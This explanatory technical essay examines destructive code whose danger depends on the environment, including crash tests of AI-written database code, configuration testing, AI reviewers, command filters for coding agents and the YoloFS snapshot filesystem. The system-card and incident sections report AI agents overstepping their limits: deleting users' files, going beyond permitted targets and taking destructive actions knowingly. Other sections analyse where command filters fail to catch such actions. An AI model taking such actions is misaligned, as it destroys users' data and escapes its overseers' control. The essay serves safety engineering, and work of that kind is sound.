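Outside the shell, most everyday checkers work more like ShellCheck than like SaSh. Squawk, which checks PostgreSQL migrations, warns about statements such as `DROP TABLE` and `DROP COLUMN`. The flagged statements nearly always do delete data, but often the developer wants them to. The warnings are useful because they make somebody confirm the deletion.

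A migration checker has more trouble with statements whose effect depends on the stored data:

```
DELETE FROM users WHERE last_login < '2025-01-01';
```

This `DELETE` removes no customers from a test database that a developer filled last week, but in production it may remove half of them. A checker can flag every `DELETE`, but it cannot determine from the code how many rows each one will remove. It also would not have prevented the Supabase loss of July 2026. Prisma emptied that database because the command contained the wrong address, not because of a problem in the migration files.

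For servers and networks, Terraform can write out a plan of what it intends to do before it does it:

```
terraform plan -out=plan.bin
terraform show -json plan.bin > plan.json
```

A Terraform plan lists each resource with an action such as create, update or delete, so a short program can reject any plan that deletes a database. Checking the plan goes slightly beyond static analysis, because Terraform reads the state file and normally queries the cloud provider while preparing it. The plan therefore contains much more information than the code alone, but only about the configuration in which somebody produced it.

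Such a rule would have rejected the deletion of the DataTalks.Club database, as long as nobody could run `terraform destroy` without the rule being checked. But Grigorev started that evening with duplicate resources that he wanted to delete. If they had included a database, the rule would have blocked that deletion too, and he would have needed an override. An override for that one database would still have protected the course platform, but switching the rule off for the evening would have left the platform unprotected.

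Rehearsal, a research tool from 2016, checks configurations for Puppet, which sets up machines from written descriptions. Like SaSh, it models the file system as a list of paths and their states. Lazarek and colleagues note that Rehearsal cannot analyze commands with arbitrary effects on unknown paths, which are common in shell scripts.

Checkers for settings usually compare each value with a schema, a description of which settings must exist and what form they take. Consider this one:

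```
DATABASE_URL=postgres://app@db-7f3a.internal/shop
```

A schema check can confirm that the setting is present and is a well-formed PostgreSQL address, which prevents failures from missing or garbled values. However, it accepts any well-formed address, whether it points to the live database or a scratch one.

### Facts that are not in the code

A team could require every test database's name to end in `-test` and reject resets of any other database. That helps, but the checker can verify only the name, so people have to keep the names accurate. The database an address refers to can also change while the address stays the same. For example, many companies keep a standby copy of their database, which becomes the live one when the main server fails.

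Several of the cases described so far depend on a fact of this kind:

| Code | What a static tool can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's test suite | It destroys the database at the configured address | Whether that address belongs to production |
| The loop that deletes users | It deletes a folder for each line of a list | Whether the list will contain a blank line |
| A script ending in `terraform destroy` | It deletes everything in the state file | What the state file will list on the day |
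| Kyoto University's backup script | Each version sets the variable that it uses | That somebody will replace one version with the other during a run |

The Kyoto case is the most extreme because neither file contains the fault. For the other three, a tool could warn that the code would be destructive under some condition, but it would have to give the same warning about much code that is safe where it runs.

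One way around this is to make the code look up the missing fact for itself. A team could put a marker in every disposable database and make the reset depend on it:

```
db = connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
if not has_disposable_marker(db):
    raise SystemExit("This is not a disposable database")
db.execute("DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE")
```

The code now refuses to reset a database that lacks the marker. Static analysis still cannot determine which database the address names, but it can check that the marker check runs before every reset in the project, because that depends only on the code. The marker has to be stored where the reset does not delete it, and people have to maintain it. If somebody creates a production database by copying a test one, the copy includes the marker and the code will allow a reset.

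## Testing the code under a second configuration

A second-configuration test runs the same test again with one feature of the environment changed. It can vary facts that static analysis cannot determine, such as which database an address points to. If the code passes only the first time, it depends on something in the first environment. When the test is a safety test, such code is safe by accident, because the environment supplied a protection that the code did not request.

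The term comes from *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026), which measured how often AI-written database code depends on one such protection. The models in the study wrote code but did not run it, so the results apply to code that a team tests and keeps, not to commands that an agent runs directly.

### A refund that happens twice

Suppose an online shop asks a model for a function that refunds an order. The function checks that the order has the status `paid` and then makes two changes to the database. In simplified form, for an order worth 50:

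```
conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 50 WHERE id = 7")
# the server restarts here
conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = 31")
conn.commit()
```

If the server restarts at the comment, the customer has received the credit but the order still has its old status. An operator notices that the job failed and runs it again. The result of the second run depends on how the rest of the program opened `conn`, the database connection.

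By default, `sqlite3`, Python's built-in library for SQLite databases, opens a transaction before the first change. A transaction is a group of changes that the database saves all together or not at all. The restart comes before `commit()`, so the database discards the credit and the second run starts from the original data. In autocommit mode, the database saves each change immediately, so the credit remains after the restart and the second run pays the customer again.

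| Mode | Before | After the crash | After the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order refunded |
| Autocommit | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order paid | Credit 100, order refunded |

The bug appears only when the function is interrupted in autocommit mode, and neither condition is unusual. Django, a popular framework for Python websites, uses autocommit by default, and new releases, time limits and memory shortages regularly kill jobs partway through. A test would miss the bug if it crashed the function with autocommit off, or if it used autocommit but let the function finish.

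### How the crash tests worked

Mahmud and colleagues wrote 24 everyday tasks, such as transferring money, importing customers and sending queued emails. Nineteen used a SQLite database, and eight of those also had an effect outside it, such as an email or a file. The other five used only files.

Ten models produced 9,100 solutions in total. Six were local code models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, which ran on the researchers' own hardware. The other four were API models, accessed online and mostly larger and newer: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b.

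A test program put each solution through these steps:

1. It ran the solution normally and went on only if the result was right.
2. It ran the solution again and crashed it just before a call that would change a database or file or send an email. It repeated this for each such call, up to 40 per solution.
3. After each crash, it inspected the data, ran the solution again as an operator would, and inspected the data once more.
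4. It did all of this in both modes and compared the outcomes.

A solution counted as unsafe if some crash in the default mode left one change saved and a related one missing. It was safe by accident if this happened only in autocommit mode, and safe by design if it happened in neither mode. For tasks that include finishing interrupted work, such as sending queued emails, a re-run that failed or repeated work also counted against the solution.

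Some solutions built supposedly unique keys from the clock, so a re-run within the same second looked safe but one a second later did not. To make the tests repeatable, the researchers started every run at the same simulated time and gave each scenario its own temporary folder. When they repeated all 202,401 scenarios, every outcome was the same as before.

### How much of the safety came from the library

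When the prompt did not mention crashes, the models wrote 1,092 working solutions that never left the database half-updated in the default mode. In autocommit mode, 54% of them left it half-updated after at least one crash. The share was 65% for local models and 44% for API models. Among individual models, it ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a local model. All of the solutions worked in autocommit mode when nothing interrupted them.

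On tasks that used only the database, 70% of the code that looked safe was safe by accident. The figure was 3% on tasks with an outside effect, such as sending an email, because rolling back a transaction cannot undo that effect.

How a solution handled transactions made a large difference:

| Style | Share of working database code | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| No transaction control | 70% | 42% |
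| A `with conn:` block | 12% | 73% |
| Its own `BEGIN` command, which opens a transaction | 19% | 0% |

A further 37% of the code with no transaction control was unsafe even in the default mode.

The `with conn:` result is the most worrying for reviewers. The refund would look like this:

```
with conn:
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 50 WHERE id = 7")
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = 31")
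```

`with conn:` only ends a transaction, by saving or cancelling it. The indented block looks like a transaction and works as one in the default mode, but in autocommit mode there is no transaction to end, so the first change is permanent before the second one starts.

One task asked for a new column in a table. Even in its default mode, `sqlite3` does not open a transaction before a change to a table's structure, so this task gives an idea of what the models write without an automatic transaction. Of the local models' working solutions to it, 98% were unsafe in the default mode, compared with 8% of all ten models' working solutions across all eleven database-only tasks.

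### Who should open the transaction

A programmer could fairly object that the refund function is fine and the test result is due to the caller, which didn't open a transaction. The function receives `conn` from its caller, and many programs leave transactions to the caller so that, say, a refund and a change to the stock records succeed or fail together.

Mahmud and colleagues reply that an operator re-runs each of these functions as a complete job, and that code which calls `commit()` has already taken charge of the transaction's end, so it must also open it. This is convincing for the refund function. If a caller did wrap it in a larger transaction, the function's own `commit()` would end that transaction early. A function can also work correctly in both situations:

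```
opened_here = not conn.in_transaction
if opened_here:
    conn.execute("BEGIN")
# ... both changes ...
if opened_here:
    conn.commit()
```

The researchers do not blame the models, because the plain prompt did not say who owned the transaction. Fault matters less to someone looking for hazards, since the customer gets two refunds either way, but it does affect the repair. A team whose callers always open transactions could remove `commit()` from its functions and run the crash test on the callers instead.

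### Telling the model, asking it and having it repair the code

Each task came in several versions that differed by one sentence. These are the shares of working database code that a crash could leave half-updated in autocommit mode:

| Added sentence | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
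| Data must stay consistent after a crash, and re-running must be safe | 52% | 27% |

Naming autocommit mode in the prompt made no clear difference to the local models, which kept relying on a transaction that the prompt had ruled out. It helped the API models about as much as asking for crash safety did. In a control with two of the API models, a note naming the default mode lowered the unsafe share by only 5 to 6 points. Naming autocommit mode lowered it by a further 32 points, so these models were evidently responding to the content of the note.

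Asking for crash safety helped both the local models and the API models. Among database code that looked safe in the default mode, the request cut the share that was safe by accident from 54% to 24%. But across all 24 tasks, 37% of the local models' working code was still unsafe in the default mode, compared with 6% for the API models. The local models also produced slightly less working code when asked to make it crash-safe.

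In the repair test, Mahmud and colleagues asked all ten models to fix 265 unsafe solutions written by local models. The API models fixed 85% to 98% on the first attempt and 95% to 99% after a second. The local models fixed 1% to 52% on the first attempt, and the best reached 61% after two. Between 13% and 34% of the local models' repairs introduced a new kind of failure, compared with at most 7% for the API models.

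Every repair request stated that the process could die at any point. Also specifying the exact crash that caused the failure raised the average success rate by only 3.2 points. A strong model apparently needs the requirement more than the details of the failure. The researchers did not measure what a repair pass does to code that is already safe, so they still recommend a crash test.

The 54% figure covers one default in one Python library, on tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so it is not a general rate for AI-written code. Each model gave a single answer without tools. An agent that ran tests might do better, though tests in the default mode would pass the same faulty code. The study had no human-written code for comparison, and people may rely on the default just as much. The comparison between the two modes is more reliable than any of the rates because it uses the same solution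 in both modes and so does not depend on who wrote it.

### Choosing the configurations

Mahmud and colleagues knew which setting to change. A team checking an unfamiliar script usually doesn't, and choosing configurations at random works badly when the trigger condition is rare. If a share *p* of environments triggers the hazard, the chance that *n* random ones all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 5, this is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95, so five random configurations miss the hazard about 95% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires 299 configurations, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05.

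| Share of environments that trigger the hazard | Chance that five random configurations miss it | Configurations needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

But if someone suspects that an unset variable is the problem, one run with that variable unset is enough to find out. Changing suspected conditions on purpose therefore takes much less work. Four changes address most of the trigger conditions described earlier.

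**Unset each variable.** A separate run should set it to empty text, which Bash's `-u` option does not catch.

The tester can **change the working directory** by starting the script from `/`, from the home folder, and from the script's own folder using only its bare name. The last run could have exposed the Steam line. Unsetting `STEAMROOT` beforehand would not have exposed it, because the script sets that variable itself.

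The tester creates a decoy database that resembles production, with a few invented customers and no marker identifying it as disposable, and gives the code credentials for it. A test suite that resets its database should stop before changing the decoy.

**Run the code twice.** The second run should follow both a complete first run and an interrupted one. This script, which replaces a folder of data with a new import, shows why:

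```
rm -rf data.old
mv data data.old      # keep the previous data as a backup
mkdir data
./import.sh           # fill the new folder
```

If the import fails halfway, the original data are safe in `data.old`. But if someone then reruns the script, its first line deletes them and its second line saves the incomplete import as the backup.

In many of these runs, the code should fail closed, which means stopping with an error when something it needs is missing. Testers can check for damage by recording every file and its contents before the run, comparing them afterwards, and treating any change outside the intended folder as a failure. This is better than relying on the exit code, since the user-deletion loop reported success after deleting everyone's files. The tests must run on a disposable machine without access to real data, because a script with the hazard will do the damage during the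 test.

For a script that reads six variables, these changes come to about 17 runs: twelve for the variables, three for the working directory, one for the decoy and at least one repeat. These runs are far fewer than 299, but they cover only conditions somebody thought of, and would not have reproduced the failure at Kyoto University, where a backup script was overwritten while it was running.

### Running tests with production's settings

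A team can also take its second configuration from production. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for human-written software in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*. An ordinary test uses default settings or hardcoded values. Their version, called a ctest, runs the same test with the values that production uses or that someone is about to deploy.

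The researchers converted existing tests into ctests by changing the few functions through which each program reads its settings. Some tests make sense for only one value of a setting. To find these, they ran the tests with other valid values, such as half or double the usual number. If a test failed with one of these values, they stopped using it to check that setting. The method produced 7,974 ctests for five large data systems, including the Hadoop file system and the HBase database.

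Sun and colleagues then reproduced 64 real failures that had followed configuration changes. The ctests detected 51 automatically and 62 after small manual edits to some of the tests. In 13 cases, the new setting was valid and exposed a bug in the code. The ctests caught 11 of these, whereas a tool that checks only whether a setting is valid could not have caught any. Creating the ctests also revealed 14 previously unknown bugs, 12 of which had been there for more than five years, although the projects routinely ran tests and static analysis.

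These results are less reassuring for hazards that destroy data silently. In 58 of the 62 detected cases, the program raised an error. A test caught a wrong result in only three, and in the remaining case the test timed out. One of the two undetected bugs was in a shell script that no test ran. The ctests also missed 28.4% of 1,055 faulty values the researchers deliberately introduced, mostly because no test exercised the effect or checked for it.

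Checking one configuration file took under two minutes for Alluxio, a data storage system, and about two hours for the Hadoop file system. A time limit on each test cut the Hadoop time to about 37 minutes.

Production settings also include the addresses of live systems, so tests that use these settings can reach those systems. Sun and colleagues recommend running ctests in a sealed environment, and GitHub's 2010 loss shows that this is essential for destructive code. Before the first run, a team should replace the credentials and block network access to the live systems.

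### Hazards that need two conditions

The refund goes wrong only when an interruption occurs in autocommit mode, so a team that changed one condition at a time would miss the problem. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, studied this kind of problem in JHipster, which generates web applications from options such as database type and login method. They tested all 26,256 valid combinations, using 4,376 hours of computing time, and 35.7% failed. Six faults explained nearly all of the failures, and each required a combination of at least two options. For example, combining the MongoDB database with social-network login produced code that did not compile.

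JHipster's developers had been testing 12 representative combinations after every change, and these exposed none of the six faults. Other ways of choosing did better:

| Combinations tested | Number | Faults found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' selection | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| All options on except one, for each option in turn | 34 | 2.4 on average |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
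| A set that includes every pair of options | 41 | 5 |
| A set that includes every group of three | 126 | 6 |

Random selection did well here because most of the faults affected many combinations. The MongoDB fault affected only 128, about 0.5% of the total. A random set of 41 combinations would miss it 82% of the time, but a set that includes every pair always catches it.

Such a set can be surprisingly small, because each run tests many pairs at once. For three settings with two values each, four runs include every pair of values:

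| Run | Interruption | Database mode | Working directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Default | Usual |
| 2 | No | Autocommit | Different |
| 3 | Yes | Default | Different |
| 4 | Yes | Autocommit | Usual |

The fourth run exposes the double refund. With ten such settings, six well-chosen runs include every pair, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

Most known software failures depend on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo) reviewed failure records from several sources, including sufficiently detailed records of 109 medical device recalls. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws behind those recalls. None of the failures reviewed, in any type of software, needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction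 rule and recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions when strong assurance is necessary.

The rule may not fully apply to environment-dependent hazards. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, as the Kyoto loss did. Their records also contain only failures that somebody noticed and explained, which probably leaves out some of the rarest combinations. In the JHipster failures, applications did not compile or build, which is much easier to notice than missing data.

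If an unset variable stops a script immediately, that run doesn't test the other changed settings, so it makes sense to change one condition at a time first and then combine the changes that didn't stop the code.

### How many faults AI-written tests catch

Even in the right configuration, a test has to detect the failure. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) examined cases where AI models write both the code and the tests. They collected 6,066 faults from Python programs written by five models, excluding any fault that at least a quarter of the available tests would expose.

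AI-written test suites with high coverage triggered about a third of these faults, meaning the program gave a wrong result on at least one test input. But they detected only 1% to 2%, because the test's expected result was usually wrong or too weak to reveal the fault. A model that works out the expected result from faulty code tends to write down what the code already does. When the researchers hid the code and gave the model only a task description, detection rose by an average of 6.6 points for one method of choosing tests and did not change for the other two. The highest detection rate for any model and benchmark was 28.6%.

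These figures are low, but the faults were deliberately difficult and the models were mostly small or inexpensive. Stronger models may do much better. *VIBEPASS* (2026) asked leading models for tests that would expose a fault. When a model found a suitable input, it also predicted the correct output about 96% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the input. The shortfall in finding inputs ranged from 57.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 4.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Hamidi and colleagues found that predicting the output was the main difficulty, possibly because their test writer was copying its expected results from faulty code.

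A project's existing tests can also miss many faulty patches. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to make 212 small changes to open-source C projects. GPT-4o, by now an old model, produced 124 patches that passed the project's test suite. The researchers inspected its patches by hand and judged only 60 correct in the projects that had test suites, so at least 64 of the 124 passing patches were wrong. Many of the original changes had come without a test for the new behaviour, so no test checked whether the model had implemented it correctly.

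AI-written tests look much better when the model is told what to test for. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five. The comparison favours the AI, because the model was given a description of each bug and the code that fixed it, while people had written their tests without either. A developer can still give a model similar help by naming a trigger condition, such as asking for a test in which `BUILD_DIR` is unset. Nobody has measured how well this works for environment-dependent hazards. Such a test may avoid wrong expected results, because it can check that files outside the build folder are still there without specifying the program's correct output.

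## What AI reviewers and the authoring agent catch

An AI model can check code as a reviewer, as the agent that has just written it, or as a filter that decides whether an agent's next command may run. A good result in one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others, because the model examines different material and can prevent different harm:

| Job | What the model examines | What it could prevent |
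|---|---|---|
| AI review | A proposed change, often with the surrounding code | A hazard in code that people keep |
| Self-check by the authoring agent | Its own code and the results of its own tests | The same hazard, before anyone else sees it |
| Command filter | One action that an agent is about to take | Immediate damage |

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI review had become more common than human review.

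### Code that suits one context and not another

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding in a Bubble*, tested whether models notice code that was correct where it came from but is wrong where it is going. In their opening example, a developer asks how to combine two status values and gets an answer that adds them:

```
status = a + b      # right for ordinary numbers
status = a | b      # right if each value is a set of on/off flags
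```

The developer's program needs to combine flags with bitwise OR, but the code adds them. Both operations give 3 for the values 1 and 2, so a test with those values would pass. For 1 and 1, the correct answer is 1, but addition gives 2, which is a different flag. All four models in the study kept the plus sign, even though they could see the rest of the developer's code.

Zhang and colleagues produced many faults of this kind from 410 short Python functions, each belonging to a larger unit of code called a class. They blanked out parts of each function, such as a condition or a library call, and had models fill the gaps without seeing the class. They kept the 3,683 versions that failed the class's tests. Each fault concerned the function's inputs and outputs, its internal logic, the names it used or the libraries it relied on.

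GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2 then had to adapt the faulty functions, this time with access to the class. The best, Kimi-K2, produced a working function in 55.93% of cases and fixed 52.47% of the individual faults. No model averaged more than 27.24% for faults in internal logic.

The models did worse when they saw plausible code that was wrong for its context than when they saw no code. They filled 71% to 72% of the blanks correctly when the faults were removed, but corrected only 50% to 55% of the faults when the code was left in. The blanks also showed the models where to look, so a second comparison used faults that would be wrong in any context. The models fixed 61% to 72% of these, but only 44% to 55% of the context faults in the same places.

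One function in the study was supposed to generate four numbers for a card game. The models did not correct a faulty version that generated five numbers and checked for five, but they did correct one that generated three and checked for five. They were better at spotting a contradiction inside the function than one between the function and its surroundings. Like the first faulty version, the loop described earlier that deletes users' folders has no internal contradiction.

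The researchers also examined 1,250 failed adaptations by hand. In nearly 60% of them, the model had overlooked the fault and copied it into its answer. Since about 45% of all adaptations failed, the models overlooked the fault in roughly a quarter of all cases. In most of the other failures, they changed the faulty part incorrectly.

Asking models to explain their reasoning rarely helped them find faults they had missed. Zhang and colleagues took 50 cases in which a model had overlooked the fault and asked it for an explanation as it adapted the code. It found the fault in one. In another, the model explained that it had changed nothing because the code was correct. That code checked whether a standard deviation was zero, but the function supplying the number could return `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. Because the researchers chose cases that the models had already failed,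 the result doesn't show how much explanations help in general.

### What this means for AI review

The study tested models on adapting code rather than reviewing it, and the newest model it tested dates from July 2025. Current models are much stronger. An AI reviewer is also asked to look for faults, and in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, human reviewers did much better when they were simply told to look for security problems.

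However, the models in *Coding in a Bubble* were given the class, which contained clues such as how neighbouring functions behaved. An environment-dependent hazard often depends on a fact that is nowhere in the project, such as whether next month's list of users will contain a blank line. A model could therefore score 100% on this benchmark and still approve the deletion loop.

In the study's relative ranking, each model did worst on the faults it had generated itself, but the gaps were small. For example, DeepSeek-V3 correctly adapted 53.24% of the functions containing its own faults, while the other three models correctly adapted 55.40% to 56.91% of them. This mildly supports having a different model review the code, but a different model given the same files still lacks any facts missing from them.

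What the reviewer knows about the environment probably matters more. In the crash tests described earlier, strong models repaired most unsafe database functions once the request said that the process could die at any point. A team could give its AI reviewer a short description of where the code will run:

```
This script runs every night from / with no arguments.
The database connection is in autocommit mode.
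The list of users comes from a spreadsheet that people edit by hand.
For each operation that deletes or overwrites data, name the
conditions under which it would affect the wrong data.
```

This is an extrapolation from writing and repairing code to reviewing it, and it depends on somebody knowing the facts. But it takes a few minutes, and a colleague who sees a wrong line in the description may correct it.

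A team can test its AI reviewer the same way as a static checker, by running it on a dangerous script and a repaired version. The reviewer gets credit for the dangerous script only if it names the trigger condition. The scripts should be new, because the model's training data probably includes the Steam line and its history.

### Destructive actions in system cards

AI companies test some destructive behaviour before they release a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026, includes a test in which the model must complete a task without overwriting changes and data that the testers have planted in its way. Higher scores are better:

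| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided it and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second column of scores is more informative, because a model that did nothing would presumably avoid overwriting anything. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautious prompts to keep their scores up, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

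The planted data make this partly a test of how the model handles an unfamiliar environment, but the score depends on what the model destroys while it works. A model that completed the task by writing a script containing `rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR"/*` would lose points only if the script ran during the test and deleted the planted data.

The same card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor did in a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. OpenAI describes most of these cases as minor but lists deleting important data among the rare severe ones. After the release, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases by mishandling the variable `$HOME`, which holds the path to a user's home folder. The agents deleted these files directly, while running with full access to the machine and no sandbox.

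OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI separately tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line.

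These results are good evidence about immediate accidents, which make up most of the public incidents, but none of them measures whether the code an agent leaves behind does harm later. An agent can respect every boundary during its task and still write a line that fails on another machine, so training it to recognise when it is overstepping doesn't address that problem.

### What a command filter knows

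A command filter checks each action an agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Because an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, the filter has to be fast and raise few false alarms.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) evaluated filters for a commercial product. The product has a list of rules, each describing a kind of action, such as permanently deleting data. A decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text, estimates how likely the proposed action is to fit each rule, and ordinary code turns those estimates into a decision.

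Beno tested 22 decision models and two general language models on invented actions. When each rule was a single sentence, one model, Jev 1.14, recognised 89.3% of the hazards but needlessly flagged 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the share of hazards it recognised to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it flagged to 4.8%. A session with 200 harmless actions would then have about 10 needless interruptions instead of 61. The rate in real work may differ, because AI models wrote and labelled the test actions and deliberately made some of the harmless ones look dangerous.

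Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a filter that usually decides without a language model. It works in three steps:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form.
2. It scores four kinds of evidence between 0 and 1 and combines them as *score = 0.3 × command + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure*. The path score, for example, is higher for writing to a system folder than for reading from it.
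3. It allows commands with low scores and blocks those with high ones. For scores in between, it blocks the command if some of the evidence is already strong, and otherwise asks a language model.

On 549 test commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.91% of the safe ones, taking 2.32 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block 90 safe ones. More than half of its blocks would therefore be mistaken.

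These figures describe deliberate attacks better than honest mistakes, because 208 of the 220 dangerous commands came from two collections of attack tests. The experiment did not measure how often CARE would catch a slip such as the misquoted deletion at the Mythic Society.

The two filters receive similar information:

| Information | Beno's gates | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | Yes | Yes, if it is a shell command |
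| Where it would run | Working directory, operating system and shell | Project folder, home folder and where links lead |
| What the user asked for | Not in the main tests | No |
| What the agent did earlier | Not in the main tests | No |

Neither list includes the values of a script's variables or identifies the production server. A filter that receives `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` can detect a deletion but cannot determine which folder the command will empty, so it either blocks every such command or lets some dangerous ones through. Static analysis has the same difficulty, but a false alarm from it takes up a minute of a developer's time, while one from the filter stops the agent.

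A check that judges one command at a time also misses how earlier steps have changed the environment, a problem Liu and colleagues place outside CARE's scope. `terraform destroy` became dangerous to the DataTalks.Club database only after the agent had restored the old state file. Beno's rule on permanent deletion names `terraform destroy`, and the recommended setting is to block such actions, so this gate might well have stopped the loss. But it would also have blocked the command if the state file had listed only duplicates and the database had not been at risk.

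### Deletions that an agent only writes down

Beno's rule on permanent deletion excludes several actions, including "a script or migration file being written that contains rm or DROP". This exception matters for environment-dependent hazards. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that version of the rule, and GPT-6 made the same exception in another version, written without seeing the first.

The exception makes sense for a filter meant to stop immediate damage. Writing a file deletes nothing, and programmers have many legitimate reasons to write code that deletes things, so a filter that stopped the agent each time would be tiresome to use. Under Beno's labels, flagging such a file as a permanent deletion would presumably count as a false alarm.

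For a latent hazard, however, the agent creates the danger by writing the file. Suppose an agent writes the Steam deletion line into a new script:

| Event | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| The agent writes the script | Examines the action, but the deletion rule does not apply |
| A colleague approves the script | Nothing, because no agent is acting |
| Three months later, a scheduler runs it with an empty variable | Nothing, for the same reason |

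Even if the gate applied this rule perfectly, it would let the hazard through, so the gate's 98.2% detection rate is not evidence about code that people keep.

Removing the exception would be a crude remedy. Beno's product lets users write their own rules, and the gate receives the text of a file that the agent is writing, so a team could instead add a narrower rule for code that deletes data without first checking the location. Beno did not test this, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Such a rule may fit better in code review, where a false alarm adds a comment to read but doesn't interrupt the agent's work.

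### Showing an agent what its command changed

An agent often doesn't realise it has done damage. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Their filesystem, YoloFS, addresses this by showing the agent which files each command changed.

When an agent runs a command under YoloFS, YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the real files as they were. The agent sees the changed version, so its next command works normally. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, modified or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent cannot do itself. YoloFS can also ask the user before a command opens a sensitive file, because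 undoing a change does not help if a program has already read a password.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 small projects, each containing an ordinary-looking command that did hidden damage. For example, a clean-up command also deleted the project's README file, and a command meant to check the code for errors deleted source files. In some projects, the agent could read the harmful script. In others, the harmful code was several scripts deep or inside a compiled program whose source code was unavailable.

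Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the remaining project, it disassembled the compiled program and asked the user before running it. GitHub Copilot also let the damage happen in 10. Codex asked for permission each time because its sandbox had blocked the command, but the request showed only the command, not the damage it would do, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

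With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of the 11 projects without being told to look for it. When the code-checking command deleted two files, Claude Code noted that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. When a packaging command deleted the source folder, Claude Code rolled back immediately, then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

In the remaining three projects, the agent noticed the changes and accepted them:

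| Task | What the command did | How the agent interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the project | Copied the source code to a staging folder, then deleted the original | Normal for a deployment |
| Install dependencies | Replaced two settings files with production defaults | Safe and expected during installation |
| Fix the configuration | Reset two settings files | Expected corrections |

In these cases, the agent had the information it needed, but the damage resembled something the task might reasonably involve. YoloFS still held the changes back so that the user could reject them. The experiment used a program in place of a human user, so it is unclear whether a person would have rejected them.

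The installation case is the most worrying for environment-dependent hazards because one of the two files was called `.env`, where projects often keep their database address. In a real project, production defaults in that file could point the next test run at the live database. Code that had been harmless would then be dangerous because the agent had accepted the file.

Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, 8 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 90%. Zhong and colleagues also used projects of only 10 to 41 lines of code, to make the damage easier to find. In a large project, where one command may change thousands of files, an agent could more easily overlook the few that matter. YoloFS does at least seem to place little burden on the user. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with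 YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user's attention about half as often with YoloFS.

In all 11 projects, the harmful command did its damage during the agent's session. YoloFS detected what had happened; neither it nor the agent predicted what the same code would do elsewhere. The earlier `clear-cache.sh` script, which is safe only when somebody gives it a folder, shows the difference:

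| How the script runs | What it deletes | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tests it under YoloFS as `clear-cache.sh /srv/app/cache` | The files in the cache | A list of deleted cache files, as intended |
| A scheduler later runs it on a server with no folder named | Everything its account may delete | Nothing, because the agent's session is over |

The list from the test is complete and correct, and it gives the agent no reason to change the script.

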